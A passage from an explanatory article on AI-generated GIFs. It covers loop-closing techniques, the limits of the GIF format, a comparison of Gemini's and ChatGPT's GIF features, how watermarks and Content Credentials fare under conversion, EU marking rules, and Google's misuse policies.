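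The last frame should not be an exact copy of the first, or the wheel would stop for a tenth of a second on every turn. The direction of movement also has to match. A pendulum hangs straight down twice in each full swing, once moving left and once moving right. If a clip starts at one of these moments and ends at the other, the two frames match, but the pendulum suddenly reverses at the bottom of its swing when the GIF loops.

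However, only the appearance has to match. A wheel with six identical spokes looks the same every 60 degrees, so it would loop seamlessly even at 100 degrees per second. Rain and flames are also easier to loop, because viewers don't track individual drops or flames.

The clip of the cat falling off the sofa can't loop seamlessly at any speed, because the cat starts on the sofa and ends on the floor, so the GIF has to jump back to the start. That rarely spoils a reaction GIF, where the restart replays the joke. The jump matters more for the "looping photo effects" in Google's announcement, such as steam rising from a cup in a still photo.

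### Closing the loop afterwards

One remedy is to have a program compare the clip's frames, find two that nearly match, and keep only the part between them. *Loopy* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this method back to a paper from 2000. Google used something similar in Motion Stills, an app that turned the iPhone's short Live Photos into GIFs. According to Gadget Hacks, the app automatically picked the best spot to restart.

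This works only if the clip contains two matching frames. The slower wheel takes 3.6 seconds to complete a turn, so there is a good place to cut in a four-second recording but not in a three-second one.

Playing the clip forwards and then backwards always brings it back to the start. Showing frames 1 to 16 and then frames 15 to 2 makes a loop of 30 frames, or three seconds, from about half the original movement. This looks natural for a nod or a swinging tail, but not for steam, which would sink back into the cup, or for the falling cat, which would float back up to the sofa.

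A converter can also blend the ends, fading the last half-second into the first. Each blended frame is a weighted average:

blended frame = (1 − a) × frame from the end + a × frame from the start

The weight a rises from 0 to 1 during the fade. The fade is hard to notice in footage of steam or water, but a cat that has moved between the blended frames appears as two transparent cats halfway through. The overlap also shortens a three-second clip to two and a half seconds.

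Researchers have refined these repairs. A method from 2003 joins the two ends of the clip along an irregular line through the pixels where the ends differ least. Another from 2013 gives each part of the picture its own loop length, so a flag and a fountain can repeat at different intervals. Dong and colleagues point out that all such methods rearrange existing frames, so they can't supply a movement the clip doesn't contain.

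### Generating the clip as a loop

A video model can instead make a clip that already loops. The simplest way is to supply the same picture as the first and last frame and have the model fill in the movement between them, which Omni has been able to do since version 1.1. The converter then drops the duplicate frame.

A clip that starts and ends on the same picture may not move at all, since staying still is the easiest way to end where it began. *Mobius* (Bi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) described this tendency in earlier models. Dong and colleagues found it again in Wan 2.2, an open video model from Alibaba. They asked for a shark swinging its tail powerfully from side to side and got an almost motionless shark.

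Training can reduce the problem. *DreamLoop* (Mahapatra, Mai and colleagues, 2026) taught video models to fill in between two pictures, then used the same photo for both ends. The researchers tested the method on scenes of water and smoke using the Fréchet video distance, which measures how much a set of generated videos differs statistically from real ones, so lower scores are better. A small version of Wan 2.2 scored 430 when a program closed the loop afterwards and 306 after the new training. However, water and smoke are easy to loop, and the researchers acknowledged that the model sometimes still produced nearly static clips. They therefore let users draw the path an object should follow, which also sets how far and when it moves.

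Bi and colleagues took a different approach that needs no training. They join the beginning and end of the noisy grid into a ring before the model starts removing the noise. With 18 time slices, the model first works on slices 1 to 18, then on slices 2 to 18 followed by 1, then on slices 3 to 18 followed by 1 and 2, and so on. Every slice comes first at some point, and the join is usually somewhere in the middle, so the model smooths it along with everything else.

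Dong and colleagues left the slices in place and changed their numbering. A video transformer gets the order of the slices from position numbers, which its layers use when they compare parts of the clip. Normally the first and last slices have the numbers furthest apart. Loopy shifts the numbering by a different amount in different layers, so the clip's starting point differs between layers. One layer has to keep the original numbers because it has an especially strong effect on the content. When the researchers shifted the numbering in that layer in Wan 2.2, a video that should have started with a glass of clear water started with black ink.

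They then used the method to make 120 looping clips, each 53 frames long at 16 frames a second, and trained several models further on them. Each clip lasts 3.3 seconds, about as long as Gemini's GIFs.

To test the join, the researchers swapped the two halves of each clip, which moved the join to the middle, and then measured smoothness with a standard metric. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the amount of movement. Higher scores are better in both columns. Mobius and Loopy both ran on Wan 2.2.

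| Method | Smoothness | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting at similar frames (2000) | 0.9733 | 1.74 |
| Joining along an irregular line (2003) | 0.9751 | 1.70 |
| Separate loop lengths (2013) | 0.9898 | 1.30 |
| Filling in between two pictures (EDEN) | 0.9824 | 0.38 |
| Mobius | 0.9892 | 2.92 |
| Loopy | 0.9925 | 3.20 |

The movement scores differ far more clearly than the smoothness scores. The unmodified model scored 0.9753 for smoothness, higher than two of the older repairs, even though it does nothing to make a clip loop. This is probably because a clip has dozens of transitions between frames and only one is the join, so a bad join barely lowers the average. A better sign that Loopy works is a study in which 40 people rated its clips above those of Mobius and another recent method for coherence, variety of movement and realism, although the researchers ran the study themselves.

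They also asked explicitly for a looping scene in their shark prompt. When Wan 2.2 was given only the text, the shark moved but the loop didn't close. Omni may do better, but someone who wants a seamless GIF from Gemini should probably ask for a loop and also describe a movement that returns to its starting point, such as "the tail swings left, then right, then back to the middle".

### What a GIF file can hold

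The current version of the format, GIF89a, dates from 1989. Its specification, CompuServe's *Graphics Interchange Format* (1990), says that GIF is "not intended as a platform for animation", although animation is possible in a limited way. Most of the limits come from the kind of pictures people exchanged over telephone lines at the time.

The tightest limit is on colour. An ordinary video frame can use about 16.7 million colours, but a GIF frame has a palette of at most 256. The file stores each pixel as a number that points to one of them. The converter has to choose which colours to keep. For the cat on the sofa, it might use most of the palette for shades of ginger and green, leaving few colours for the wall.

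All the frames can share one palette, or each can have its own. A full palette takes up only 768 bytes, so thirty of them add about 23 kilobytes. Separate palettes reproduce each frame more accurately, but a plain wall may flicker because the palette shade closest to its color changes from one frame to the next.

The lack of colours is most visible on smooth surfaces. For example, a wall that gradually darkens towards a corner turns into a few flat stripes. Dithering hides the stripes by mixing pixels of two available colours, which the eye blends from a distance. The converter does the dithering, so the GIF specification doesn't cover it.

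A common kind of dithering passes each pixel's error on to the next. Suppose a row of the wall has a brightness of 100 and the palette has only 90 and 120. The converter gives the first pixel 90, which is 10 too dark, so it raises the second pixel's target to 110. The nearest available value is 120, which is 10 too bright, so the third pixel's target drops to 90. The palette has that exact value, so no error carries over and the pattern repeats. The row becomes 90, 120, 90, 90, 120, 90, with an average of 100. Real converters spread the error over several neighbouring pixels in two dimensions. Dithering makes the picture grainy, and the grain may shimmer when the pattern changes between frames.

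After setting the colours, the converter compresses the pixel numbers with LZW, a method named after Lempel, Ziv and Welch. LZW builds a table of patterns that have already appeared and replaces each repeat with a short code. In a row of 480 identical green pixels, the first code stands for one pixel, the next for two, the next for three, and so on. Thirty-one codes cover the whole row, and at 9 bits each they take about 35 bytes instead of 480.

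LZW is lossless, so the player recovers every pixel number exactly. The damage to a GIF's colours happens earlier, when the converter reduces them to 256. Lossless compression can't discard detail that viewers wouldn't miss, so it does badly on fur and film grain. Dithering makes this worse by replacing flat areas with patterns that are harder to compress. *3.4 GIF. Graphics Interchange Format*, a page of notes at the University of Vienna, recommends the format for small images with sharp edges and few colours, a description that fits a cartoon cat much better than a photorealistic one.

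### Timing, looping and silence

A GIF stores the time between frames in whole hundredths of a second. This works for 10 frames a second, with a delay of ten hundredths, and for 25, with a delay of four, but 24 frames a second would need a delay of 4.17. If a converter gives all 72 frames of a three-second clip a delay of four hundredths, the GIF lasts 2.88 seconds and plays about 4% too fast. The converter can correct this by giving every sixth frame a delay of five, which restores the full three seconds.

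CompuServe did not define a loop command, but it did define a block in which any program can store its own data, headed by an eight-character name and a three-character code. In the 1990s, the makers of the Netscape browser used this block to store the number of repetitions, with zero meaning forever. Other programs adopted the idea, and looping GIFs still carry the label NETSCAPE2.0. The loop instruction doesn't change the frames, so a three-second GIF can still jump visibly each time it restarts.

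The GIF specification has blocks for pictures, plain text, comments and program data, but none for sound. Google's *About animated GIFs*, a help page for its Web Designer software, lists audio among the features that GIF export does not support. The same page allows GIFs of up to five minutes, and CompuServe set no limit on the number of frames, so the three-second length is Google's choice for Gemini and not a limit of the format.

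### Why GIFs are short and small

Before compression, each pixel of a 256-colour GIF takes up one byte, so the size is easy to work out:

size in bytes = width × height × frames per second × seconds

A three-second GIF of 480 by 270 pixels at 10 frames a second has 30 frames of 129,600 pixels each. At one byte per pixel, that comes to about 3.9 MB before compression. At 1280 by 720 pixels and 25 frames a second, the same three seconds come to about 69 MB.

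| Frame size | Frames per second | 3 seconds | 15 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 480 × 270 | 10 | 3.9 MB | 19.4 MB |
| 480 × 270 | 25 | 9.7 MB | 48.6 MB |
| 1280 × 720 | 10 | 27.6 MB | 138.2 MB |
| 1280 × 720 | 25 | 69.1 MB | 345.6 MB |

LZW compression reduces these figures by an amount that depends on the pictures. Reducing the frame size saves the most space, because halving the width and height removes three quarters of the pixels. *What is a GIF?*, a guide from the video software maker Wave.video, also recommends lowering the resolution and frame rate. Wave.video's software exports GIFs of no more than 15 seconds.

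Keeping the camera still also reduces the file size. A GIF frame doesn't have to cover the whole picture, so the converter can store the sofa once and then only the rectangle in which something changes. If the cat only flicks its tail inside an area of 160 by 120 pixels, the 3.9 MB fall to about 0.7 MB before LZW compression. This works only if the background is identical from frame to frame. If the video model adds slight flicker or dithering adds shifting grain, the converter has to store the sofa again unless it ignores small differences.

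Modern video formats compress much more than GIF does. They can record that a patch of fur has moved a few pixels to the left instead of storing the fur again, and they discard detail that viewers are unlikely to notice. At a typical 5 megabits per second, three seconds of 720p video take up 1.9 MB, about half the uncompressed size of the smallest GIF in the table, and the video has far more colours and smoother movement.

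That is why many services convert GIFs to video when someone uploads them. Some don't produce GIFs at all. Renoise, which sells an AI GIF generator, delivers looping MP4 clips and tells customers who need a .gif file to convert the clip themselves. Its promise of "far better quality than a .gif" is marketing, but it is technically reasonable.

A GIF from Gemini may therefore go from video to GIF and back to video before a friend sees it. The second conversion makes the file smaller but can't restore the colours that the first one removed.

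### What Gemini's files probably contain

Google has given only the file type and approximate length. Neither its announcement nor the help page, as McNeal reported it, mentions the frame size, the frame rate, the palette or how the loop closes.

Gemini very probably makes the GIF with a smaller picture and fewer frames than the 720p video at 24 frames a second, perhaps something near the top of the table. Keeping the full size and frame rate would take 66 MB before compression, and even if LZW halved that, the GIF would exceed Gmail's 25 MB attachment limit.

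Reducing the clip to 10 frames a second would cut the cat's fall from eight frames to three or four. The remaining frames may also be unevenly spaced, because 24 frames a second doesn't divide evenly by 10. The converter has to skip ahead by two frames, then three, then two again, which makes steady movement slightly jerky. Keeping every second frame avoids this and gives 12 frames a second.

To make the clip loop, Google could supply the same picture as the first and last frame. That would suit a GIF that starts from a photo but not the falling cat, because the cat would have to get back onto the sofa within three seconds. The app might choose a method to suit the prompt, or it might just add the loop instruction and leave the jump between the last frame and the first.

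Anyone with access to the feature could settle much of this by downloading a few GIFs. The free program ImageMagick lists the size and delay of every frame. Delays of mostly four hundredths of a second, with an occasional five, would mean that Gemini keeps 24 frames a second. Stepping through the frames would show how the loop closes. If the second half mirrors the first, Gemini plays the clip backwards, and if faint double images appear near the restart, it blends the ends. A clean join is harder to interpret because it could come from matching end frames, a model that generates loops, or chance. Ruling out chance would take a dozen or so GIFs with different movements, preferably including a wheel with one red spoke.

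## Gemini's GIFs compared with ChatGPT's and with GIF libraries

OpenAI makes ChatGPT's GIFs with Images 2.6, an image model that draws a short series of still pictures, which ChatGPT plays in quick succession. Gemini's video model generates a continuous clip instead, and most of the differences between the two products follow from this. For example, a GIF from ChatGPT may have only six frames, so stepping through it takes less time than stepping through one from Gemini.

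### How ChatGPT makes a GIF

The user describes an animation or uploads a photo. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布Images 2.6* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Verge article, OpenAI demonstrated the feature with a one-line request for a GIF of a dancing cat. The user can play the finished GIF at any speed from half to double, step through it frame by frame, and change individual frames.

Before November, ChatGPT could make GIFs only indirectly, for example by writing a program to assemble them. *Creating Animated GIFs/WebPs Using ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a method in which the user asks for ten pictures one by one, saves them under numbered file names, packs them into a zip file, and uploads it with a request to join them into a GIF. Oberoi noted that shortly before the new release, ChatGPT's own GIFs only simulated movement by placing two slightly different pictures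 side by side.

The hard part of making a GIF from generated pictures is drawing the same subject each time, since any GIF program can join the pictures. *ChatGPT can now turn text prompts and photos into animated GIFs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Images 2.6 keeps a subject recognisable enough from picture to picture for flipbook-style animation.

An image model can make a GIF's frames in at least two ways. It can draw them one after another, using the earlier ones as references, or it can draw them all in one large picture, which a program then cuts apart. The second method makes it easier to keep details consistent, such as the color of a white paw, because the model works on every frame at once. But the frames have to share the available pixels, so a picture of 1536 by 1024 pixels yields six frames of 512 by 512. It is unclear which method OpenAI uses.

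### Six pictures or a three-second clip

The table compares the two products as OpenAI, Google and the early reports describe them. Gemini's frame count is inferred from the clip's length and typical GIF frame rates.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of model | Image model | Video model |
| Frames | Six in several published examples | Probably 30 or more |
| Length | Depends on the frames and the speed | About three seconds |
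| Starting material | Text or photos | Text, up to five images and, in some regions, one video |
| Speed control | 0.5× to 2× | Not mentioned in early reports |
| Editing single frames | Yes | Not mentioned in early reports |
| Use without a paid plan | All users | Eight countries according to Google's post, seven according to McNeal |

Gemini's GIFs should be smoother than ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT shows six frames for a fifth of a second each, the loop lasts 1.2 seconds and plays at five frames a second, about half the rate of an ordinary GIF. The speed control changes how long each frame stays on screen but doesn't add frames. At half speed, the loop lasts 2.4 seconds and the movement is jerkier. At double speed, it looks smoother but lasts only 0.6 seconds.

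However, a flipbook doesn't have to space its frames evenly in time. An ordinary GIF made from a realistic clip shows the cat's fall in only three or four frames and spends the rest on the cat before and after. An image model can devote all six pictures to moments in the fall, such as the slipping paws, the startled face and the cat upside down in mid-air. Cartoonists have long chosen poses this way, and viewers accept the gaps in a drawing, but the same gaps make a photorealistic GIF look like stop-motion.

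It is less clear which approach keeps a cat more consistent. An image model drawing six pictures has fewer chances to add an extra leg than a video model generating 72 frames. But the image model has to redraw the sofa each time, and if the armrest moves by a few pixels, the background wobbles, though this can be charming in a hand-drawn style. A video model's neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so its errors tend to appear as gradual drift, and a three-second clip leaves little time for that.

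Viewers are also less likely to notice the loop restarting in a flipbook, because every frame differs visibly from the one before. In a smooth clip, the jump from the last frame to the first stands out because it is the only one.

Fewer frames make a smaller file, too. At 480 by 270 pixels, six frames take up about 0.8 MB before compression, compared with 3.9 MB for thirty.

Making a GIF from separate pictures isn't necessarily cheaper than making it from video. At Google's developer prices, six pictures of about one megapixel from its own image model would cost 20 cents, and a three-second Omni clip at 720p would cost 21 cents. OpenAI's costs may be quite different, but the comparison shows why a company with a good video model has little reason to build GIFs from separate pictures.

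### Correcting the result

ChatGPT offers more direct control than Gemini. If a cat has an extra leg in the fourth frame of a six-frame GIF, the user can open that frame and ask for a correction without changing the other five. Gemini makes corrections by generating new frames, which may contain new mistakes. The easiest way to change only the speed of a Gemini GIF is probably to edit the frame delays in another program.

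Frame editing is practical because there are so few frames. Removing a lamp by hand from thirty pictures would be tedious. Even with six, an edit can make one frame differ from its neighbours. OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*, a help page from September that predates the GIF feature, warns that changes to a still picture may spread beyond the selected area. If removing the lamp from one frame also changed the sofa, that change would flash up once in every loop.

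Gemini is the better choice for someone who starts from a video, at least where Google allows video uploads. The reports on ChatGPT mention only text and photos as starting points, and PCWPlus.hu's *A ChatGPT végre megkapja azt a képszerkesztő eszközt* (2026) adds that ChatGPT can't yet modify an uploaded animated GIF. So users can't fix a GIF from Gemini in ChatGPT's frame editor.

ChatGPT has its own advantages for drawings. According to the September help page, users can sketch in the phone app and ask for a finished picture based on the sketch. One of OpenAI's examples for the new model turns a hand-drawn owl on lined paper into an animated character. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here* reports that Images 2.6 also lets users upload a reference picture once and keep it for later edits, which should help someone who wants a set of reactions from the same cat.

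### Who can use ChatGPT's version

Access to ChatGPT's GIFs is simpler. TechRadar reported on 5 November that OpenAI had released Images 2.6 on every subscription level, including the free one. Oberoi reported that it was reaching all users on the web, desktop and phones. Neither report lists any countries. People without a paid plan in Italy or Poland can't yet make GIFs in Gemini under any reading of Google's announcement, but they can try ChatGPT. OpenAI also offers the model to developers and in Codex, its coding tool.

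"All users" doesn't mean unlimited use, and a free user may run out of attempts in either app. Gemini's GIFs are very probably for adults only, but OpenAI's September help page says parents may be able to control whether a linked teen account can create images, which implies that teenagers can do so by default. That page covers still pictures, though, and OpenAI may have set other rules for GIFs.

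Waiting may also be less disruptive in ChatGPT. OpenAI warned in September that a picture could take a few minutes, but users could keep using ChatGPT in the meantime. Google's August instructions for ordinary videos told users to start a new chat if they didn't want to wait.

### What testers got

The Chinese technology site ifanr tried ChatGPT's GIFs within a day of their release. Its article *GPT Images 2.6 突然发布，蓝色大肥鱼实现 GIF 表情包自由* (2026) shows six results. Three feature a fat blue fish, a meme about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that was popular in China at the time. The fish looks shocked in one, gives a cheeky thumbs-up in another, and eats a bowl of rice in the third.

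The other three tests were more demanding. ifanr requested a six-frame loop of a cartoon apprentice wizard who waves a wand, loses control of the spell, gets a face full of soot, shakes it off and returns to the opening pose. The model showed the sequence fairly completely. Another six-frame GIF had an orange cat kneading dough, sneezing, getting dough on its nose and licking it off. ifanr judged that the model had largely followed the prompt and kept the style and the background bakery reasonably consistent.

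For the last test, ifanr uploaded a black-and-white line drawing of a bird. The model kept the lines, added pink cheeks, and made the bird blink and hop while hearts floated out. This took 1 minute and 6 seconds.

ifanr concluded that Images 2.6 suits short loops with small movements, and that it belongs to a different line of products from models for long videos, complex camera work or storytelling. Its own tests were more ambitious than that. A spell that backfires is a small story, and the model told it in six pictures. The likely reason is that a flipbook can skip from one event to the next, as a comic strip does, whereas a video has to show what happens in between.

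Six results from one site, mostly cartoon characters, are too few to show how often the model fails. OpenAI's examples are also too few, and the company chose them. Two of them, from the creative platform OpenArt, show a cartoon office worker who weeps when share prices fall and celebrates when they rise. Both have six frames, with the same character, camera position and background throughout. The prompts specified all of this in detail, so a one-line prompt may give a less consistent result.

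ifanr and TechRadar, whose reviewer tried the feature on a photo of a pet cat with a Halloween theme, published their tests fifteen days before Google released GIFs in Gemini. They therefore could not have put the same prompts through both products. McNeal reported on Gemini's version without describing any results. Google's example of a woman with laser eyes shows what the company wanted people to see, and there is no ChatGPT GIF from the same prompt to set beside it.

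ifanr's prompts would make a useful comparison because they should favour different products. Both ought to manage a bird that blinks and hops. The apprentice should suit ChatGPT, because Gemini would have to fit at least four events into three seconds, or about 0.75 seconds for each. Kneading dough should suit Gemini, because the dough changes shape continuously and six pictures can't show much of that. A fair test would also include a photo of a real cat, and run every prompt several times.

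### Was Google catching up?

McNeal's remark about "catch-up" fits the release dates, but the Google app code from 5 October shows that Google was preparing a GIF button a month before OpenAI's announcement. The strength of that evidence depends on what the code contains.

Besides the phrase "animate this image into a GIF", the lines that 石井 published specify the button's size, its play icon, and its position beside the download button on a generated picture. The button's visibility is set to "gone", which in an Android app hides a button and leaves no empty space for it. So by 5 October, Google had worked out where the button would go and what request it would send to Gemini, but had kept it switched off.

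The code is much weaker evidence of how close Google was to a release. A button that sends a ready-made prompt is much easier to build than a model that can answer it well, and the published lines don't name a model. Jetstream warns that the features it finds in app files may still be undecided. Developers often abandon such features or change them beyond recognition.

The code also doesn't show that Google began first. OpenAI must have been working on its GIFs for some time before 4 November, and its earliest code could be older than Google's button. Neither company needed to get the idea from the other, since people had already been joining ChatGPT's pictures into GIFs by hand, and Google's Motion Stills app had turned iPhone photos into GIFs years earlier.

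Google and OpenAI most likely worked on the feature at the same time, and OpenAI finished first. Google released GIF generation fifteen days after Omni 1.2 Flash, but that timing doesn't show whether it was hurrying to catch up with OpenAI or had been waiting for its own model.

### A GIF that everyone knows

Both companies also compete with GIF libraries. McNeal told readers they no longer needed Giphy or Tenor. Google owns Tenor, so its promise that people won't have to search for GIFs also applies to its own library.

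Unlike a new GIF, one from a library can have a meaning that the recipient already knows. When someone sends Homer Simpson backing into the hedge, the recipient recognises the character and the scene, and has probably seen other people use the clip in the same way. A generated GIF of an unknown man backing into a hedge shows the same movement, but the recipient has to work out what it means. If the generated GIF shows the sender's own cat backing into the hedge, it becomes a joke about Homer and works best on people who know the original.

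Generated GIFs can also use shared references. ifanr's blue fish was funny because its readers had already seen it in their group chats. The model gave it a new expression. Reusing a familiar character this way is probably more promising than inventing one for every message, although a well-known character may raise questions of permission that someone's own cat does not.

Vlk's Czech report, *ChatGPT vám nově vytvoří a upraví animovaný GIF*, was gloomier, with a headline bidding farewell to legendary memes and predicting a wave of AI slop in chats. The worry has some merit, because a GIF becomes famous when a great many people send the same one, and fewer will get that chance if everyone generates their own. But people can still forward a good generated GIF, and a group of friends can turn one into a running joke within a week. Gemini's templates also encourage people to send variations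 on the same few reactions.

In return, a generated GIF can match what the sender wants more closely than a library GIF. A library is unlikely to have a GIF of a ginger cat falling off a green sofa with a small parachute, and it won't have one of the sender's own cat.

In an ordinary conversation, searching a GIF library is faster than generating a GIF. A search for "shrug" takes a few seconds, while ifanr's bird GIF took over a minute, and any correction means another wait. By then the conversation may have moved on. Searching also doesn't use up an allowance, whereas a free Gemini user may have to stop after a handful of GIFs. Generating one is more worthwhile if people save it to use again. A good GIF of one's own cat looking disgusted could take five minutes to get right and then be reused for years.

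OpenAI's usage figures don't show whether people will switch from GIF libraries to generated GIFs. OpenAI reported that its users create 4 billion images a week, up from 3 billion in September according to 凤凰网. But it published the figure on the day it announced GIFs, so the total can't show how popular they became. The figure also counts the images people create, including failed attempts, rather than the ones they send. To find out whether generation is replacing search, one would need to know whether people send fewer GIFs from libraries as they send more generated ones.

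Until such figures are available, generation seems more likely to add to searching than replace it. People who want a quick shrug or a famous scene have little reason to wait for a model to make one. Generation is better suited to private jokes and to the commercial uses that OpenAI suggests, such as animating a brand's mascot or a product photo. Town, a start-up that makes an AI office assistant, already uses Images 2.6 to animate its own character, Monty, who appears above the text box while users wait for a reply.

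## Marking AI-made GIFs and limiting misuse

According to Google DeepMind's product page, everything created or edited with Omni in the Gemini app carries both SynthID, an invisible watermark in the picture, and Content Credentials, a signed record attached to the file. This should include GIFs, since Omni makes them in the app. But the page doesn't mention GIFs specifically, and converting a clip to a GIF could damage the watermark and remove the record.

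### The watermark and the signed record

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's watermark for pictures works. One neural network, the encoder, changes a finished picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, checks later copies for the resulting pattern without needing the original picture or the prompt. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can add the watermark to the output of any of its models. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

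Content Credentials, which follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), hold more information. They can list the company that signed the record, the edits to the file, and whether anyone used AI. The signature covers the file's bytes, so a program can detect any change made after signing.

The record is also much easier to lose. Re-encoding, resizing, a screenshot or a platform's upload process will strip it or make it invalid (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*). Gowal and colleagues note that this often happens by accident.

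People can't see either mark. Gemini also has a visible watermark, but TechRadar reported that Google made it optional in August 2026. A recipient who wonders whether a GIF is AI-made therefore has to check the file.

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains how a recipient can check a file. They sign in to Gemini, upload the file and ask something like "Is this AI-generated?" Gemini looks for both marks, although its iPhone app can't read Content Credentials yet. Files can be up to 100 MB and videos must be shorter than 90 seconds, so Gemini's own GIFs should fit easily. Each person gets about ten image checks and ten video checks in 24 hours.

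Google doesn't list the accepted file types there, and it is unclear whether Gemini treats an animated GIF as a video or a still picture. For a video, Gemini reports which parts contain the watermark. Google has said it checks both sound and picture, but GIFs have no sound. If Gemini treats the GIF as a still picture, it might check only the first frame. If it rejects the file, the recipient can try a tightly cropped screenshot of one frame.

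A positive result deserves more trust than a negative one. Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID with other watermarks, setting each detector to raise a false alarm on one unmarked picture in a thousand. The Gemini app may use a different setting. Kazempourradi and colleagues found a much higher false alarm rate for one type of detector for TrustMark, an openly available watermark. It detected a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version.

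Google's AI may have created or edited a file even if the check finds no watermark, although Google tells users otherwise. Google itself acknowledges that many alterations can make the watermark undetectable and that very simple pictures, which could include a cartoon shrug on a white background, may not have enough detail to hold one. The check also recognises only content from Google's own tools, so a negative result doesn't rule out the use of other companies' AI.

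### Whether a GIF can hold the record

A GIF can carry Content Credentials. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, puts them in the same kind of block that holds the NETSCAPE2.0 loop instruction. The block is named C2PA_GIF and comes before the first frame. It stores the credentials in pieces of up to 255 bytes, so 10,000 bytes of credentials take 40 pieces. Programs that don't recognise the block can skip it and play the GIF as usual.

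Google has the software to write such a block. *Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026) presents an open-source version of the code behind nearly 40 Google products that support Content Credentials. Google's project page, *Credentio*, lists GIF among the formats the code can both check and sign. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Supported file formats*, which covers a separate set of developer tools, also includes GIF.

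However, a record attached to Omni's video doesn't carry over to the GIF automatically. Gemini has to write and sign a new one after the conversion, and Google's software list doesn't show that the app does this. Anyone with a GIF from Gemini can check by opening the downloaded file in a text editor and searching for "C2PA_GIF" near the start. If the name is there, the file almost certainly contains a record, but confirming the signature requires a C2PA verification tool.

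Even then, the record may be lost. Many services convert GIFs to video, which usually removes the block containing the record, and pasting a GIF into a message may also remove it. Just cropping the GIF in an ordinary editor can make the record invalid, which Gemini reports as an error.

If a file loses its C2PA record, the standard allows a watermark in the picture to be used to find a copy stored online. But Gemini's checker doesn't support records stored outside the file, so this probably wouldn't help a recipient who relies on that checker.

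### Whether the watermark survives 256 colours

SynthID has a better chance of staying with the GIF because it is part of the picture. But it has to survive the reduction to 256 colours, whether Google adds it to the full-size clip or to the smaller frames.

Dithering may help preserve the watermark. Suppose the watermark raises the brightness of part of a wall from 100 to 101, and the palette has only 90 and 120. No single pixel can show a difference of one, but dithering mixes the two shades to match the average brightness, so the share of brighter pixels rises from 33% to 37%. A decoder that compares whole areas could detect this increase, but a pattern that changes from one pixel to the next would probably be lost in the grain that dithering adds.

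Dropping frames should do less damage to the watermark. If every frame carries it, a GIF that keeps 30 of a clip's 72 frames still has 30 marked frames for the decoder to examine.

Gowal and colleagues list compression and quantization (rounding to fewer values) among the everyday changes that SynthID should withstand. Google also controls the conversion in Gemini and can test whether its decoder still finds the watermark afterwards. Android Authority reported that Google had promised digital watermarks for an earlier tool that made short animated images for businesses.

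The watermark therefore probably survives in the file the user downloads. It is less certain to survive after a messaging service shrinks the GIF and converts it back into a video.

### Tests of other video watermarks

*COVER* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what that second conversion does. The researchers hid messages in 500 AI-generated clips, compressed the clips in four common video formats at three strengths each, and measured how many bits of each message they could still read. The clips had 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, about as small as a GIF in a chat.

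Random guessing would get 50% of the bits right. The researchers' watermark got 93.72% right on average, 2.68 percentage points more than the best earlier method. At the most damaging setting, it got 73.72% right, compared with a previous best of 68.90%.

Whether these accuracies are high enough to detect the mark depends on how many errors a checker allows. In one of their tests, Kazempourradi and colleagues required enough matching bits that an unmarked file would pass by chance at most once in a million, which for a 100-bit message means at least 74. At 93.72% accuracy, about 94 bits match and the clip passes easily. If errors fall at random, about half of the clips would pass at 73.72% accuracy and about one in six at 68.90%.

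These results don't transfer directly to Gemini. Cao and colleagues tested their own method on video formats, whereas converting a video to GIF mainly loses colours. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that even slight differences in how two types of processor converted colours changed some watermark bits. However, a checker that only has to detect a watermark may succeed even when the whole message can't be read. A simple, direct test would be to send twenty GIFs from Gemini through several messaging apps and check every copy that arrives for a watermark.

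### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect them as AI-made. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't prescribe a technique or a threshold. It therefore doesn't specify how many times a GIF's watermark must survive being forwarded.

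The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this duty to 2 December 2026, but only for systems that were on the market before 2 August. Whether Gemini's GIFs qualified is arguable, because Google launched the app long before August but released Omni 1.2 Flash in November. The postponement ended less than two weeks after the GIF launch, so Google now has to mark the GIFs it offers in Germany and France. It is therefore unlikely that Google deliberately left them unmarked.

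Another part of Article 50, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. The duty is lighter for evident satire and doesn't apply to purely personal use, such as sending a GIF to a group of friends.

### Google's rules in three cases

In its August rules for Gemini videos, Google requires users to have the rights to any photo they upload and to respect other people's copyright and privacy. It also forbids making or sharing videos to deceive, harass or harm others. Google may refuse to generate a video, remove it, or close the user's account. It wrote these rules before the app could make GIFs, but they very probably apply to GIFs too, since these come from the same app and the same family of models.

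Users must also follow Google's Prohibited Use Policy for generative AI. The December 2024 version bars sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification, and content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery. A sexual GIF of an acquaintance would be unacceptable even if it were meant as a joke.

The rules are harder to apply to **photos of friends**. Suppose a user photographs a friend at a birthday party and asks Gemini to make the friend roll their eyes. The user probably has the rights to the photo, so there is little to object to if the friend likes the idea. If someone else took the photo, the user may need that person's permission as well. The user could also turn the same photo into a GIF of the friend being sick on the cake and send it around to humiliate them. Gemini can't determine from a photo who took it or whether the friend agreed, so in practice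 the rules rely on users to follow them. Users can avoid most problems by asking permission first.

**A GIF of a politician doing something that never happened** breaks Google's rules if it is made to deceive people. A photorealistic GIF of a prime minister shoving an old man at a campaign event could deceive many people, while one of the same prime minister with laser eyes would deceive nobody. But a satirist might type the same prompt as someone trying to deceive, and a GIF made as satire may look like news once someone forwards it without the caption. The August rules contain no general ban on depicting politicians. Gemini may still refuse such requests, but the early reports don't describe anyone trying.

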